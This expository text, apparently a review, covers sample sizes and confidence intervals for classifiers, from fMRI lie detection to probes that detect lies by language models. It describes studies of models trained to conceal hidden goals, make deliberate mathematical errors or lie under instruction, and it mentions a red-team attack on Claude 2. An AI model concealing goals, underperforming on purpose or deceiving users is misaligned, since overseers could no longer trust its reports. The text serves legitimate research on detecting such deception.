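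They then gave the two groups a real difference. With a single split or nested cross-validation, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77 percent with 700 people. The leaky scheme often gave a perfect score with fewer than 60 people, but its accuracy fell as the sample grew because the inflation from the leak shrank faster than the classifier improved. If many researchers in a field chose their measurements this way, published accuracies would fall with sample size even if journals accepted every paper.

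Vabalas and colleagues blame leakage for the inflated results of small studies, while Flint and colleagues attribute them mainly to chance in small test sets. These findings are compatible. Vabalas and colleagues averaged 50 runs, and leakage raises that average but chance does not. Flint and colleagues measured the spread of 1,000 results in an analysis without leakage. Nested cross-validation therefore removes the bias but not the spread, and a single result from 30 people can still be 15 points too high even when it is used.

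Part of the decline must have a more innocent explanation. Small studies often recruit similar patients at one hospital, while large ones combine different patients, scanners and hospitals. But the samples that Flint and colleagues drew at random varied just as widely without these differences in recruitment, and Varoquaux cites a 2017 autism study in which pooling data from several sites improved prediction.

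### Lie detection by brain scan

The closest human counterpart to a lie probe is a classifier trained on brain scans of people who are lying. In *Classifying spatial patterns of brain activity with machine learning methods*, Davatzikos, Ruparel and colleagues (2005) scanned 22 male students who each held two playing cards and had to admit to holding one and deny holding the other. The students were told they could keep $20 if they concealed the lie. Each gave 24 lies and 24 truthful answers, which made 1,056 brain images in all. The classifier correctly classified 99 percent of its training images and 88 percent of held-out test images. A linear method was correct on only 66 percent.

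The held-out images came from the same 22 students as the training images. In a stricter test, the team averaged the images of each student's lies into one image and those of his truthful answers into another, and held out one student at a time. The classifier got 39 of 44 images right, or 89 percent, so it worked on people it had not been trained on, though the test included only 22.

The main problem was the design of the task, which more students would not have fixed. A student pressed "yes" only for the card he admitted to holding, about one press in ten, and "no" for all the others, including the one he lied about. In their review of the field, *fMRI Lie Detection*, Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues (2014) point out that the difference in brain activity may reflect the choice between a rare and a frequent button press.

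Kozel and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Deception Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, tested their method more carefully, developing it on 30 people and then trying it on 31 others. Each participant pretended to steal either a ring or a watch and then denied taking either, so one denial was true and the other was a lie. A 2009 replication correctly identified 25 of 29 people when they were being deceptive, according to FORRT's entry in a catalogue of replications.

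Other classifiers did much worse on the original data. *Feature selection for fMRI-based deception detection* (Jin, Strasburger and colleagues, 2009) used one image of lying and one of truth-telling from each of the 61 people. One standard classifier was 55 percent accurate, and an approach modelled on that of Davatzikos and colleagues stayed below 60 percent. Jin and colleagues suggested that the participants or the classifier's settings might explain the difference. Accuracy rose when they used only 124 of 65,166 points in the brain, but they had selected those points using all 61 people before the leave-one-out test began, so leakage may explain most or all of the gain. In *Decoding the processing of lying using functional connectivity MRI* (2015), a classifier using 17 brain connections, the number at which it had performed best, was 83 percent accurate on 32 people.

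Few of these studies established how often the test would flag an honest person as lying. Farah and colleagues found one exception, a later experiment by Kozel's group. It started with 25 people, and the test had already detected their lies about the ring or watch. Some then committed a second mock crime, and everyone denied it. The test detected every guilty person but also flagged 67 percent of the innocent people. If liars were rare, nearly everyone it flagged would be honest.

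Farah and colleagues also pooled 23 studies and found that several regions at the front and sides of the brain were more active during lies than during truthful answers. But the studies shared a flaw. Participants usually lied about an object they had chosen or handled, which they would remember and notice more than the others. In one experiment, three people each picked a number and later saw it among others. Some of the same regions responded more strongly to the chosen number, even when participants only looked at it without answering. A classifier could therefore score well by detecting that an object was familiar. For the same reason, the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* (2016) warns against inferring a particular mental process from activity in a region alone.

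Two companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, began offering brain-scan lie detection in 2006 and claimed accuracies as high as 90 percent. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* (Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen, 2013) describes a 2009 child protection hearing in which the defence tried and failed to use a No Lie MRI test to support a parent's denial of abuse. By 2013, no court had accepted a brain scan as evidence that a witness or defendant was telling the truth. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen thought the method fell short of the legal standard of reliability, mostly for reasons that had little to do with sample size. For example, people could defeat the test by doing mental arithmetic at the right moments, and nobody had tested it on juveniles or people with addictions. In trials published between 2001 and 2006, researchers had also discarded the scans of 38 of 192 participants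 because of head movement or insufficient data, whereas a court could hardly exclude a defendant for moving.

### How many people are enough?

The answer depends on whether the people are needed to train a classifier, to test it, or to show that it works elsewhere.

No general figure exists for how many people are needed to train a classifier. In the depression data, accuracy stopped improving at about 30 people because the classifier could learn only a simple linear rule. Flint and colleagues expect more complex classifiers to need more data, although deep learning did no better in the 2018 competition when trained on about 1,000 people. In the simulation by Vabalas and colleagues, where ten of the 50 measurements were informative, accuracy kept rising until the sample size reached about 700.

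The number of people needed for testing is more definite, because it can be worked out from the margins of error. Testing on a hundred people is enough to show that a classifier beats guessing if its true accuracy is 75 percent, but not to tell whether that accuracy is 70 or 80 percent. Distinguishing those two takes several hundred people, and reducing the margin of error to 3 percentage points takes about a thousand. Flint and colleagues suggest that researchers publish their trained classifiers so that others can test them on their own scans. This would provide large test sets without anyone sharing patient data.

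The main dispute is over studies that look for links between the brain and behaviour or illness. In 2022 Marek and colleagues argued that such studies need thousands of participants. The largest links they found explained less than 0.5 percent of the variation between people. Critics replied that effects can be much larger under good conditions, so smaller samples may be enough. Goltermann and colleagues side partly with the critics. They drew samples of different sizes and tested whether an association found in four fifths of the people explained any variation in the remaining fifth. They then looked for the smallest sample size that passed this test in 97.5 percent of draws. Their two strongest effects needed 100 people, a weaker one needed 150, and an effect that explained 0.5 percent of the variation needed 400. The point with no true effect never passed, even with all 3,401 people.

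This standard is lenient, since an association passes even if it predicts only slightly better than nothing, and such a weak prediction would be useless for diagnosis. Estimating a weak effect accurately still takes a far larger sample. Researchers also do not know in advance how strong an effect is, and small pilot studies exaggerate it.

None of these figures applies to a new hospital with a different scanner and different patients. Goltermann and colleagues held out people from the same three cohorts they had trained on, and they say their thresholds do not apply to independently collected data. How well a classifier predicts at a new site depends on the number of training sites as well as the number of people. Varoquaux cites two studies that trained on many sites and predicted as well at a new site as for new people at a familiar one, but there is no agreed minimum number of sites. *From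 Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues, 2026) reviewed 278 studies that used machine learning to detect or predict the disease. Only about 4 percent had tested their classifier on an independent group of patients.

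## How many test prompts does a stated error rate need?

Once researchers have fixed a probe's weights and threshold, it classifies each new answer either correctly or incorrectly. If the prompts are independent, the number of errors behaves like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The sample sizes below assume independence. Related prompts, such as variants of one template, need larger samples because they widen the spread of results, as Qiu (2026) found in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*.

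*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy across all similar questions. A claim that a probe detects one kind of lie in one model (claim 2) is about accuracy across all similar questions, so it needs the error margins that follow.

### From 34 cases to several hundred

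Just's classifier classified 31 of 34 people correctly, or 91 percent. If its true accuracy were 76 percent, it would get 31 or more right only about 2.5 percent of the time. If its true accuracy were 98 percent, it would get 31 or fewer right about as rarely. The exact 95 percent interval (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) therefore runs from about 76 to 98 percent.

This interval would be too narrow even without the leak, because it treats the 34 predictions as independent although their training sets overlap almost completely. Training a probe on one set of prompts and testing it once on another avoids this problem.

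To plan a test, they can turn the calculation round. For an expected accuracy p and a margin of error d, the approximate number of prompts is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

At 91 percent accuracy, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires 126 prompts, and a margin of 2 points requires about 790. Halving the margin always requires four times as many prompts.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives numbers based on an interval that is more reliable in small samples. They nearly match the formula at expected rates of 70 and 80 percent and are larger at 90 and 95 percent:

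| Expected rate | Cases for ±10 points | Cases for ±5 points | Cases for ±2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

Only lies count toward a true positive rate, and only honest answers count toward a false positive rate. If a quarter of the answers in a test set are lies, measuring a true positive rate of 90 percent to within 5 points takes 580 answers.

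Lies are usually scarce in test data. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same difficulty for a scanner that searches records of AI agents' work for rule violations. A hundred real violations are enough to measure a detection rate of 85 percent to within 8.5 points, but random sampling finds that many only if violations are common. The probe of Al Zami and colleagues caught 32 percent of 139 lies, so its true detection rate could have been anywhere from 25 to 40 percent.

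### Error bars near 0 and 100 percent

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged AI researchers to report a standard error with every test score. For a share p of n answers, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. Miller also calculated that, under plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference between two models four times out of five takes 969 questions, and so suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. This calculation assumes that both models answer the same questions, which removes some of the noise because the same questions tend to be hard for both. For the same reason, it is better to compare two probes on the same answers.

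Miller's interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many tests are too small for this approximation. They simulated test sets with known true accuracies and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal interval did so 92.5 percent of the time instead of the intended 95.

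That small shortfall is an average over true accuracies from 0 to 100 percent. The normal approximation is worst near the ends of the range, where a good lie detector's error rates fall. Suppose a probe's actual false positive rate is 1 percent and researchers test it on 100 honest prompts. They will see no false alarms in 37 percent of such tests. In those tests, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0 percent. The 95 percent interval therefore contains the actual rate only about 63 percent of the time.

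Normal intervals can also include impossible values:

| Result | Normal | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 of 34 correct | 82–101% | 76–98% | 77–97% | 77–97% |
| 34 of 34 correct | 100–100% | 90–100% | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| 1 false alarm in 100 honest answers | −1–3% | 0.03–5.4% | 0.2–5.4% | 0.2–5.4% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the last two. For k successes in n trials, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

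[k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²).

The effect is close to adding two successes and two failures to the data, which keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width when there are no errors. The Bayesian interval assumes, before seeing the data, that every true rate is equally likely, and takes the middle 95 percent of a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution.

Work published in 2026 mostly supports this criticism. Anglin found that when the true rate was high and there were fewer than 50 cases, normal intervals often contained the true value less than 90 percent of the time, and sometimes less than 60 percent. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results on 15 to 100 items. Both also warn against the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test answers. If a test set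 contains no errors, neither does any resample, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, as the normal interval does.

Arawjo criticises one of Bowyer and colleagues' proposals, a Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions, because it deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. An older formula by Bonett and Price was more reliable in the worst cases. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide, while Anglin accepts both it and the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval is a sensible default for a single share. The exact interval is preferable for a safety guarantee, because it contains the true value at least 95 percent of the time.

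The standard error of balanced accuracy is half the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors of its two shares, the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. If a probe flags 70 of 100 lies and 10 of 100 honest answers, its balanced accuracy is 0.80 with a standard error of 0.027, or a margin of about 5 points. This margin again relies on a normal approximation. For smaller sets, researchers can instead draw random values from the Bayesian posterior distributions of the two shares and average each pair.

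These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports what happened when other sources of error were added to the published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents. The published intervals separated four of 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but the wider intervals overlapped for all 16.

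### A test with no errors

A probe that raises no false alarm in a test may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the actual rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent honest prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, researchers need enough prompts to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a rate of 1 percent, this gives 299 honest prompts. Showing a detection rate above 95 percent, or a miss rate below 5 percent, takes 59 lies without a miss. Because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p, the upper bound after n trials without an error is roughly 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. The rule also applies to a probe that flags no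 lies. At its original threshold, the probe of Al Zami and colleagues flagged none of 139 lies, so its detection rate there was probably below about 2 percent.

The bound is one-sided because a lower limit is unnecessary when the rate may be zero. Software that reports a two-sided exact interval gives an upper limit of 1.2 percent for 299 prompts without errors, and lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 368.

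A single error raises the requirement considerably:

| Errors in the test | Honest prompts to show false positives below 1% | Lies to show detection above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 |

Planning for exactly 299 prompts is risky even with a good probe. If the true false positive rate is 0.5 percent, half the claimed limit, the chance of no false alarms in 299 prompts is only 22 percent. For an 80 percent chance of showing that this probe's rate is below 1 percent, researchers would need about 1,900 honest prompts, which would allow up to 12 false alarms.

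### Setting a threshold on 100 honest prompts

These calculations assume a fixed threshold, but researchers usually have to set it first, using honest answers. If they set it to flag 1 percent of 100 honest answers, it flags only the highest-scoring one. The threshold then depends on that single answer, and replacing the answer could move the threshold a long way.

*FARE* (2026), a paper on detecting when a provider has secretly swapped one image generator for another, gives the exact distribution of the actual false positive rate. If researchers set the threshold at the r-th highest of m honest scores, that rate follows a Beta(r, m + 1 − r) distribution. This holds for any distribution of scores, provided they are independent and continuous.

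The table applies the formula to a target of 1 percent. The last column assumes that the scores of honest answers and of lies follow bell curves of equal width, with centres three standard deviations apart. Such a probe has an AUROC of 0.98 and would catch 75 percent of lies at a false positive rate of exactly 1 percent.

| Honest answers used | Answers flagged | Actual false positive rate (95% range) | Lies caught |
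|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03–3.6% | 32–89% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5–1.7% | 66–81% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8–1.2% | 73–77% |

Two teams using the same probe could report detection rates of 40 and 85 percent at "1 percent false positives" if each set its threshold using its own 100 honest answers. Testing on thousands of lies would not reveal the cause, because the error comes from the small samples of honest answers.

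The exact position of the threshold also affects the actual false positive rate. Any threshold between the two highest of 100 scores flags one of those 100 answers. By default, the Python library NumPy places the 99th percentile just above the second-highest score, so the actual rate averages about 2 percent rather than 1.

To be 95 percent confident that the actual false-alarm rate is at most 1 percent, researchers also need 299 honest answers if they set the threshold at the highest score among those answers. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) makes this calculation for systems that look for defective products. With 150 normal examples and the threshold at their highest score, researchers can claim only that the rate is at most about 2 percent.

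Getting close to a target rate takes many more honest answers. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) gives the rule n ≈ 4/(r²p), where n is the number of honest answers, p is the target rate and r is the acceptable error as a fraction of p. Keeping a 1 percent rate between 0.75 and 1.25 percent takes 6,400 honest answers, and keeping a 0.1 percent rate within the same 25 percent of its target takes 64,000.

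Honest answers are easy to collect, so these numbers are feasible, but the answers must resemble those on which the probe will run. Adding unrepresentative answers would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong threshold. According to Cooney and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noted that small changes to the probe's design, such as reading a different layer, could also greatly alter the share of lies caught.

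### The standard error of an AUROC

An AUROC also varies with the test set. With 78 lies and 112 honest answers, it rests on 8,736 pairs. These pairs are far from independent, since each lie appears in 112 of them. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, a paper on medical imaging, give a standard error that takes this into account. For an AUROC of A, with n_L lies and n_H honest answers, it is

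SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n_L − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_H − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_L n_H)}.

Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen lies both score higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Q₂ is the probability that one randomly chosen lie scores higher than two randomly chosen honest answers. Researchers can estimate both from their data or, when planning a test, use the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

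Those 78 lies and 112 honest answers come from Al Zami and colleagues' test on identical replies, where the probe's AUROC was 0.779. The approximations give Q₁ = 0.638 and Q₂ = 0.682, and A² is 0.607. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.17, 2.40 and 8.37, and add up to 10.94. Dividing by 8,736 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.035 and a 95 percent interval of 0.71 to 0.85.

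Random directions reached an AUROC of 0.733 on the same replies, which is inside the probe's interval. The probe could still be better, because the two figures share much of their sampling error, so a proper comparison would analyse the difference between them directly. But 190 replies leave the probe's AUROC too uncertain to support fine distinctions.

The standard error of an AUROC depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. The full denied-knowledge set had 139 lies and 2,000 honest answers, and the probe's AUROC of 0.936 had a standard error of about 0.0145. With only 139 honest answers, the standard error would have been 0.0154, so the other 1,861 barely reduced it, although they would be valuable for setting a threshold. Collecting more lies would have reduced the standard error much more.

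Comparing two probes takes larger samples than measuring one. Hanley and McNeil calculate that if the two probes use separate test sets, each set needs 176 lies and 176 honest answers to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90.

When an AUROC is close to 1, a symmetric interval can extend above 1, as the normal interval for a share can. With 40 lies and 40 honest answers, an AUROC of 0.99 has a standard error of 0.011, so the interval would extend to 1.01. A common fix is to compute the interval for ln(A/(1 − A)), where A is the AUROC, and convert its ends back to AUROC values, which gives 0.91 to 0.999.

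### When lies are rare

The probability that an alarm is correct depends on how common lies are, which neither AUROC nor balanced accuracy takes into account. If a share b of all answers are lies and the probe has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

tb / [tb + f(1 − b)].

If a probe detects 90 percent of lies and flags 1 percent of honest answers, and one answer in 1,000 is a lie, only about 8 percent of the answers it flags are lies. In 100,000 answers, it would flag 1,089, of which 90 would be lies. On a test set that was half lies, about 99 percent of the answers the same probe flagged would be lies.

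When lies are rare, the classifier therefore needs a much lower false positive rate, and showing a lower rate takes more honest prompts. For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the rate would have to be about 0.09 percent. Showing that takes about 3,300 honest prompts with no false alarms. A test on 299 honest prompts with no false alarms is consistent with any rate from zero to 1 percent, so the share of real alarms could be anywhere from 8 to 100 percent.

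A probe whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful if people check each alarm. In the example, lies are about 80 times as common among flagged answers as among all answers, and a reviewer would read 1,089 answers instead of 100,000. For that use, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* treats the share of real cases caught as the main measure, since a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a case the detector missed.

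## Which prompts count as independent?

The sample sizes worked out so far hold only if each prompt adds new information. Test sets for lie probes often break that condition, because researchers put a limited number of questions to a model many times. Goyal and colleagues used Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest answers from open-weight language models. The dataset's developers asked each model whether statements such as "Bishkek is a name of a city" were true, sometimes after instructing it to deceive, and kept between 6 and 12 transcripts per statement. A probe that misjudges one transcript about Bishkek will probably misjudge others. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the dataset has 5,432 transcripts about only 461 statements.

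### The design effect

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of transcripts in each cluster, here a statement, and r is the correlation between the probe's results on two transcripts from the same cluster. Dividing the number of transcripts by D gives the effective sample size.

The formula follows from the variance of an average. Each transcript scores 1 if the probe classifies it correctly and 0 if not, and these scores have variance σ². For m scores from one statement, the variance of the sum is the total of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of rσ², so the variance of the average is σ²[1 + (m − 1)r]/m. If the scores were independent, it would be σ²/m.

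Suppose there are 450 statements with 12 transcripts each, and r is 0.5 for illustration. Then D is 6.5, and the 5,400 transcripts count as about 830 independent ones. If a probe is right 90 percent of the time, this r means that after it misclassifies one transcript about a statement, its chance of misclassifying another transcript about the same statement is 55 percent instead of 10 percent.

| Transcripts per statement | Total from 450 statements | Effective size, r = 0.1 | Effective size, r = 0.5 | Effective size, r = 1 |
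|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| 2 | 900 | 818 | 600 | 450 |
| 12 | 5,400 | 2,571 | 831 | 450 |
| 100 | 45,000 | 4,128 | 891 | 450 |

The effective size cannot exceed the number of statements divided by r, which is 900 when r is 0.5. Going from 12 transcripts per statement to 100 would barely increase it, whereas 5,400 different statements with one transcript each would have an effective size of 5,400.

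Even small correlations matter when clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation (r) of 0.1, a test has an effective size that is 29 percent of its nominal size. It also notes that putting an effective size into an exact formula gives only a rough answer. If a test produces no false alarms on 300 independent honest transcripts, the upper limit on its false positive rate is just under 1 percent. If those transcripts came from 25 statements and r was 0.5, they would count as only 46 independent transcripts, and the upper limit would be about 6 percent.

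The same paper discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2 percent. The published count does not show how often a user sending these prompts would receive a harmful response, because the same prompt can produce both harmful and harmless ones. On one of the four prompts, the attack worked in about half of the sampled responses.

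The correlation also depends on the measure. If a probe scores everything about Bishkek too high, it catches every lie about Bishkek but also flags every honest answer about it. These effects partly cancel in balanced accuracy, but they make the true positive rate and the false positive rate less certain. Researchers should therefore calculate separate design effects, using only the lies for the true positive rate and only the honest answers for the false positive rate. Llama's 3,045 lies come to 6.6 per statement, so with an r of 0.5 they provide about as much information as 800 independent ones.

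### Resampling statements instead of transcripts

Nobody has to guess r once the results are in. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which take the correlation from the data. For n results in K clusters, the standard error of the average is

SE = √(T₁² + T₂² + … + T_K²) / n,

where T is the sum, within one cluster, of each result's deviation from the overall average. Suppose a probe classifies three transcripts about each of four statements, and it gets every transcript right for three statements and every one wrong for the fourth. Its accuracy is 0.75. The four totals are 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and −2.25, and the standard error is 0.217, exactly what four independent results would give. The ordinary formula treats the 12 results as independent and gives 0.125.

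A bootstrap can do the same job, and it also works for AUROC. Researchers draw statements at random, rather than individual transcripts, and include all the transcripts of each statement drawn. They then recompute the figure and repeat the process thousands of times. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this method for repeated answers to one question. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, uses it for most of its intervals. For one set of results, the researchers had 670 answers to 52 prompts but had kept only the overall rates, so they could not resample. They calculated the intervals as if they had 52 answers, which made them about 3.6 times as wide as if all 670 had been treated as independent. This is cautious because it amounts to setting r to 1.

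Clustered standard errors come out too small when there are too few clusters, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 as the usual minimum. Bowyer and colleagues simulated data in which each cluster had its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the overall rate. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model with the same clustered structure contained it as often as intended at every sample size. The test favoured that model because the simulated data followed its assumptions, but this does not explain why the normal interval with clustered standard errors failed in small samples.

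### Splitting by statement

Related transcripts also cause leakage if some are used for training and others for testing. In the part of Liars' Bench that Goyal and colleagues used for training, an answer counts as a lie when the model, instructed to deceive, misjudges a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. The statement and answer together determine the label, so a reply that Bishkek is not a city is always labeled a lie. A probe trained on six transcripts about Bishkek could classify the other six by memorizing which answer was wrong, without detecting anything about lying.

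Goyal and colleagues prevented this by putting all transcripts about a given statement in either the training set (337 statements) or the test set (145). Not every model had usable transcripts for every statement, so the test sets covered 129 to 142 statements, with 1,475 to 1,678 transcripts each. At an r of 0.5, each test set is equivalent to roughly 250 independent transcripts.

The number of transcripts also overstates the variety of the training data. When the team increased the training set from 100 to 3,000 transcripts, the AUROC of probes with access to one hidden layer rose from 0.92 to 0.98. For Llama, 100 random transcripts would cover about 90 different statements, and 3,000 would cover nearly all of the 320 or so available. The number of different statements would therefore increase less than fourfold, although the number of transcripts increased thirtyfold.

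To show the uncertainty, they redrew the split eight times and calculated an interval from the variation among the eight results. The interval reflects how much the result depends on which statements land in the test set. But all eight splits used the same 482 statements, and any two test sets shared about 30 percent of their statements, so the interval is probably too narrow for a claim about statements outside the collection.

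The statements cover six topics, such as cities, companies and chemical elements. A split by statement puts all six topics in both the training and test sets, so the result applies to new statements about those topics. To claim that a probe works on new topics, researchers would need a stricter split that holds out whole topics, which would leave them with six clusters.

Hollinsworth and colleagues faced the same choice with AI agents. They tested probes on 21,720 steps by one model, from 700 runs of 14 scenarios, and resampled whole runs to compute their intervals. Those intervals suit a claim about further runs of the same scenarios, but for a claim about new scenarios the sample size is 14. The scenarios differed, for example, in how often honest runs were mislabelled. When the team checked its labels for that model, about 14 of the 350 honest runs contained a step that the labelling model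 had wrongly marked as sabotage, and 10 of those runs came from a single scenario about allocating money to charities.

### How much wider the intervals become

Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on hidden goals let us estimate real design effects. They asked models trained to conceal a goal whether the models had it, and took up to eight answers per question. To get honest denials, they asked about goals the models did not have. They computed confidence intervals by resampling questions together with all their answers. The table compares four of these intervals with intervals from Hanley and McNeil's formula, which treats every answer as independent. The last column is the squared ratio of the two widths, a rough estimate of the design effect.

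| What the model conceals | Lies / honest denials | AUROC | Answers treated as independent | Questions resampled | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An animal welfare agenda | 153 / 505 | 0.94 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.90–0.96 | 1.3 |
| A habit of promoting itself | 261 / 209 | 0.90 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.85–0.95 | 3.2 |
| Deliberate errors in mathematics | 282 / 277 | 0.63 | 0.58–0.67 | 0.54–0.71 | 3.2 |
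| An assumption that the user is a woman | 621 / 475 | 0.81 | 0.78–0.83 | 0.73–0.87 | 7.8 |

The model that assumes its user is a woman gave the most answers but has one of the widest intervals. Its 1,096 denials carry about as much information as 140 independent ones. Each question has at most eight answers and the design effect is near eight, so repeating a question added almost no information. For the animal welfare model, repeating questions was nearly as good as asking new ones. So no single value of r suits all lie probes, or even one kind of probe on one kind of lie.

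Hollinsworth and colleagues were less strict in a test on 90 politically sensitive questions about which Chinese models often make false statements. They sampled 25 answers per question at a time until they had at least 100 clearly deceptive and 100 clearly truthful ones, then computed intervals by resampling individual answers. Every probe except the smallest model's had an AUROC of at least 0.98. But the truthful answers came from only 2 to 22 questions, depending on the model, and the team acknowledges that its intervals understate the variation between questions.

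If 100 truthful answers came from only two questions, resampling questions would hardly have helped, because two are too few to estimate how much questions vary. With r at 0.5, those answers would count as about four independent answers. Having so few questions also creates a possible bias that a confidence interval doesn't account for. If a model answers truthfully mainly on certain subjects, a probe whose scores vary by subject may separate truthful from deceptive answers because their subjects differ. This is less likely because the probes were not trained on these questions, but comparing truthful and deceptive answers to the same question would be a better test.

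### When prompts share both a question and an instruction

Answers in the main test set of Cooney and colleagues overlap in two ways, because they share both questions and instructions. The set contains about 5,000 answers to the paired trivia questions, with one lie and one honest answer for each of about 2,500 questions. The team drew the instructions at random from 64 that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying, so each lying instruction produced about 39 lies.

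Many lies share an instruction, which can make the estimated share of lies caught less precise. The questions don't add to this problem because each contributes only one lie. If the results for two lies under the same instruction correlate at 0.1, the design effect is 4.8, and the 2,500 lies count as about 520 independent ones. A detection rate of 80 percent then has a margin of error of 3.4 points instead of 1.6. Adding questions would help little, since 64 instructions at that correlation can never count as more than 640 independent lies. The false positive rate is even more fragile, because a single honesty instruction that always set off the probe would by itself produce a rate of 1.6 percent.

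Measures that combine lies and honest answers have to allow for both overlaps. Economists use two-way clustering for data of this kind:

V = V(questions) + V(instructions) − V(answers).

Each V is a squared standard error. The first comes from clustering by question, the second from clustering by instruction, and the third from treating answers as independent. Subtracting the third avoids counting each answer's own variation twice. The smaller of the two cluster counts limits how reliable the result is, and 64 is only slightly above the usual minimum.

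A clean split must also keep the training and test data from sharing any questions or instructions. Cooney and colleagues tuned their probes on 3,000 answers with different trivia questions and another 10 instructions of each kind. Researchers who have to split a single collection lose a lot of data. If they reserve 30 percent of the questions and 30 percent of the instructions for testing, and the two are mixed at random, 49 percent of the answers can be used for training and 9 percent for testing. The other 42 percent combine a training question with a test instruction, or the reverse, and must be left out.

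It is therefore better to write many instructions and use each a few times. A language model can write thousands, but if they paraphrase a few ideas, such as role-play or a threat, all the instructions based on the same idea belong to one cluster.

### What matched pairs remove

Using each question once for a lie and once for an honest answer also creates matched pairs, so a probe cannot tell the two apart by the question's difficulty or subject. Pairing also reduces noise. If the two scores in a pair correlate at 0.5, their difference has half the variance it would have for unrelated answers. Researchers should resample whole pairs to keep this advantage.

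The instruction still differs within each pair. Goyal and colleagues gave their probes the user's message and the reply but left out the system prompt, which contained the instruction. The instruction still influences the activations for the reply, because the model has it in context while computing them. They accept that their probes may have partly learned to recognise a request to lie, which would help explain why the probes did much worse on other kinds of lie.

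Varying the wording prevents a probe from relying on any one phrase, but all 64 lying instructions ask for or encourage a lie. Adding more instructions reduces the clustering but doesn't remove this confound. Liars' Bench offers a partial check because its models sometimes ignored the instruction to deceive and answered correctly, and it labels those answers honest. Comparing these answers with lies told under the same instruction would hold the instruction constant, though a model may disobey mainly on unusual statements.

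Hollinsworth and colleagues built pairs of prompts without asking the model to lie in either one. They chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a remark that the answer key marked a certain option as correct. In one version this was the model's own answer, and in the other it was a different option, which the model then argued for. They then asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key and supplied the reply "Yes", which was true in the first version and false in the second. Both prompts contain a hint, so a classifier cannot tell them apart by detecting whether a hint is present.

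The models' written reasoning reintroduced a difference between the deceptive and honest cases. On some models, the hint appeared in the reasoning in 98 to 100 percent of the deceptive cases but only 60 to 74 percent of the honest ones. The team removed the reasoning for its main results. On the models tested both ways, every AUROC was higher with the reasoning included, and part of that gain may have come from the classifier detecting mentions of the hint.

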